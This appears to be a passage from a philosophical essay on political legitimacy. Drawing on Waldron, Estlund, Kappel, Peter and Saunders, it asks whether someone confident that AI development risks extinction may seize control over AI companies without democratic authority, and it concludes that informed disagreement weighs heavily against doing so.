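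Waldron's argument against letting courts overrule elected legislatures applies only to societies whose democratic institutions work reasonably well, so it doesn't protect a dictatorship. He doesn't assume that those institutions usually get the right answer.

A can fairly ask both philosophers why, if B's objection counts against a seizure, A's objection doesn't count against a government that lets the companies carry on. A must also live with, and may die because of, a judgement A rejects. Estlund (2000) warns in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement* that if every objection that was neither crazy nor vicious were a veto, no government would be legitimate, because every possible arrangement has decent opponents.

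Estlund's answer in *Democratic Authority* is that people need to be able to accept how decisions are made, but not every decision. A jailer who is sure a convict is innocent still must not free him, and a vigilante must not punish someone a jury has acquitted, even though juries make mistakes. Estlund thinks verdicts bind people partly because trials are better than chance at finding the truth. A coin toss would be just as fair, but nobody would feel bound by it. By the same reasoning, A can be right that the government's AI policy is reckless and still be bound by it. Estlund says this authority has limits but doesn't say where they are. A policy that would kill everyone seems likely to exceed them.

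A could also reply that these arguments are mostly about values and rights, whereas A and B mainly disagree about facts. Kappel (2017), in *Fact-dependent policy disagreements and political legitimacy*, argues that disputed facts create the same problem. He imagines a society whose members share the same values but are split over one fact that determines which policy is best. He considers eight things that might make a policy legitimate and finds fault with all of them. For example, acting only on what both sides already believe could be catastrophic if the disputed danger is real. People can't defer to experts if they disagree about who the experts are. And after a vote, the losers will think the majority was misinformed.

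This helps A, because it means no existing procedure has a perfect claim to settle AI policy. But one of the eight candidates is acting on whatever is true, and it fails because the other side can't recognise it as true. A would face that problem even if A acted on a correct estimate of 50%. An elected legislature comes closer than A does to meeting the requirements, and Kappel suggests that people might have to use whichever procedure comes closest.

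### When being right is not enough

In *Truth and Uncertainty in Political Justification*, Fabienne Peter (2020) argues that political decision-makers should assume they may be making a mistake, because political mistakes are common and affect huge numbers of people. Some philosophers think a political decision has at least some justification if it is in fact right, however uncertain everyone is about it. Peter replies that this sounds convincing only while we imagine people who are right. People about to make a terrible mistake often can't tell, because their situation seems the same to them as it would if they were right. She is mainly concerned with uncertainty about right and wrong, but she thinks uncertainty about facts calls for caution too.

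Peter's most difficult example is a rising party that may be fascist. People who *know* that it would do great harm have a valid argument for banning it, even while everyone else is confused, but people who merely happen to be right do not. A resembles the first group in having a well-supported estimate, but A knows only that there is a 50% chance of catastrophe, which is much less than knowing that a catastrophe is coming or that a seizure would stop it. Peter is also discussing arguments that people put to each other in political debate, and she leaves open whether the decision they argue for is justified overall. Even if A may validly make an argument in public, that does not permit A to act without the public.

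Peter is more open than Estlund to basing authority on expertise. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* (2019), she argues that this is sometimes possible, provided the expert's instructions also give people a reason to act that they wouldn't get from advice alone. In her example, a flight attendant who knows how to get passengers out of a plane in an emergency can have real authority over them, but one who panics and shouts instructions that happen to work doesn't.

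But when people validly contest the experts' claims, Peter thinks authority must come from arrangements that make people accountable to one another. A and B are like two equally well-trained flight attendants, one shouting at the passengers to get out and the other to stay seated. Neither gains any authority by physically restraining the other.

If the evidence permits both estimates, as permissivists think it might, B's complaint is even stronger. In *Epistemic Foundations of Political Liberalism*, Peter argues that political institutions need a public justification because people can hold incompatible moral and religious beliefs and all be justified. In a later book, Peter adds that respecting citizens' will isn't enough for legitimacy, because political decisions must also respond to the evidence. A government that ignored strong evidence of a coming catastrophe would therefore have a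 weaker claim to obedience. That would give A serious grounds to criticize the government, but it wouldn't give A the government's authority.

### Saunders's principle

William Saunders worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning. In *Principles for the AGI Race* (2024), he proposed eight principles for people in his former position. The first is to seek "as broad and legitimate authority for your decisions as is possible under the circumstances." Saunders criticises the Manhattan Project for keeping its work secret from most of Congress. He thinks a decision to risk the whole world should ideally involve the public and people outside the United States, and should at least involve people with no conflict of interest. He accepts that secrecy is sometimes necessary, but says developers can ask about hypothetical situations in advance without revealing what they have built.

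Some readers had doubts. One replied that large groups are often confused and settle for the lowest common denominator. This reader preferred answering to a few trusted people who examine one's decisions closely, in a way that outsiders can check. Another would have emphasized informing the public instead of seeking its authority. Saunders conceded that he might have been too idealistic, but still thought people should try to involve more people.

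These are reasonable doubts about how a company should decide whether to release a model, but they do little to support A's case. The few trusted people would have to include some who might say no, and A can inform the public without seizing control. A's best defense is the phrase "under the circumstances", because in a sudden emergency there might be nobody to ask. But if A has time to ask and the answer is no, A can't go ahead and still claim to have followed the principle.

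### Rescuing people who disagree

Someone can pull a stranger out of the path of a bus without first getting them to agree on how fast it is going. This is a good objection to the idea that protecting people always requires their agreement. But the rescuer stops one danger and claims no authority over the stranger, who is immediately free to complain or step back into the road.

Switching off a single AI system could be like pulling the stranger out of the road, if the people entitled to decide could switch it on again. But A expects catastrophe from whoever builds such systems. To prevent that, A would have to decide which research to allow, inspect other companies' computers and punish people who disobeyed, for as long as the danger lasted. Informed people would disagree about all of this, and being right about extinction wouldn't qualify A to settle it.

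The comparison also leaves out something that favours A. The stranger is mostly risking their own life, while B's company is risking everyone's.

### Developers already impose the risk

AI developers expose the public to a disputed risk without asking permission, so A can fairly ask why only A needs it. Saunders describes a discussion at OpenAI about how to handle systems in its highest category of risk, which included some that could threaten all of humanity. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. OpenAI did commit not to release such systems unless it could reduce the risk, but its chief executive kept the main say over whether a system was safe enough and could overrule the safety advisers.

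If it is wrong to impose a disputed estimate on people who had no say, that arrangement is wrong too. The directors of such a company could hardly complain that A had ignored their opinion, but the public could still complain, because it had no say in either decision. The companies' conduct is wrong because a few people decide for everyone. A's rule would have the same fault with fewer checks, since companies are still subject to laws and courts.

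Governments also have only a limited claim to decide for everyone. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, and the rest of the world doesn't vote in its elections. But Waldron treats legitimacy as partly comparative, so A would need a better claim than an elected government has, and nobody has elected A.

A could largely avoid this problem by stopping the company and immediately handing the decision to a legislature or an international body. That would delay the decision but leave it with the people entitled to make it. A would have to accept their answer, even if it was to let the company carry on. But if A is willing to accept it, A should normally be able to show them the evidence without stopping the company first, unless the danger would arrive before they could meet.

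### Respect and survival

The bluntest objection is that respecting people's views does them little good if they die, and that extinction would end democracy too. Waldron agrees that outcomes matter a great deal and that some questions are unsuitable for a vote. It would be wrong for people in an overcrowded lifeboat to vote on whom to throw overboard, but they could fairly vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. Voting on AI policy is closer to voting on the general rule, because the voters face the danger along with everyone else.

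The objection also assumes that the seizure saves everyone. On the earlier figures it probably wouldn't, even if A's 50% estimate is correct, and people would then lose their say without that rescue. Survivors would still have disagreements to settle, but might have lost their means of settling them. Latham-Gambi calls the political sphere "a fragile achievement" that needs continual support.

### Can this reason be outweighed?

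If people's right to share in the decision were absolute, the necessity claim would fail however likely the catastrophe was, and it wouldn't matter whether A or B had the better estimate. This is hard to accept, because an absolute right would forbid an unauthorised one-hour shutdown that was certain to save everyone, including the people whose permission A hadn't obtained. Neither Estlund nor Waldron treats the right as absolute, since Estlund thinks political authority has limits and Waldron is defending only democracies that work reasonably well.

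More plausibly, the right is weighty but can be outweighed, which would be one reason to give extra weight to harm that infringes people's rights. The necessity claim could then succeed in principle, but informed disagreement would count against it even if A was correct. That disagreement would count only a little against a short halt that others could reverse, and far more against open-ended rule.

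A would have a better answer to those who disagree if the case for acting relied only on what they already accept. B's 1% may justify strict regulation, but on the earlier figures it doesn't justify a seizure.
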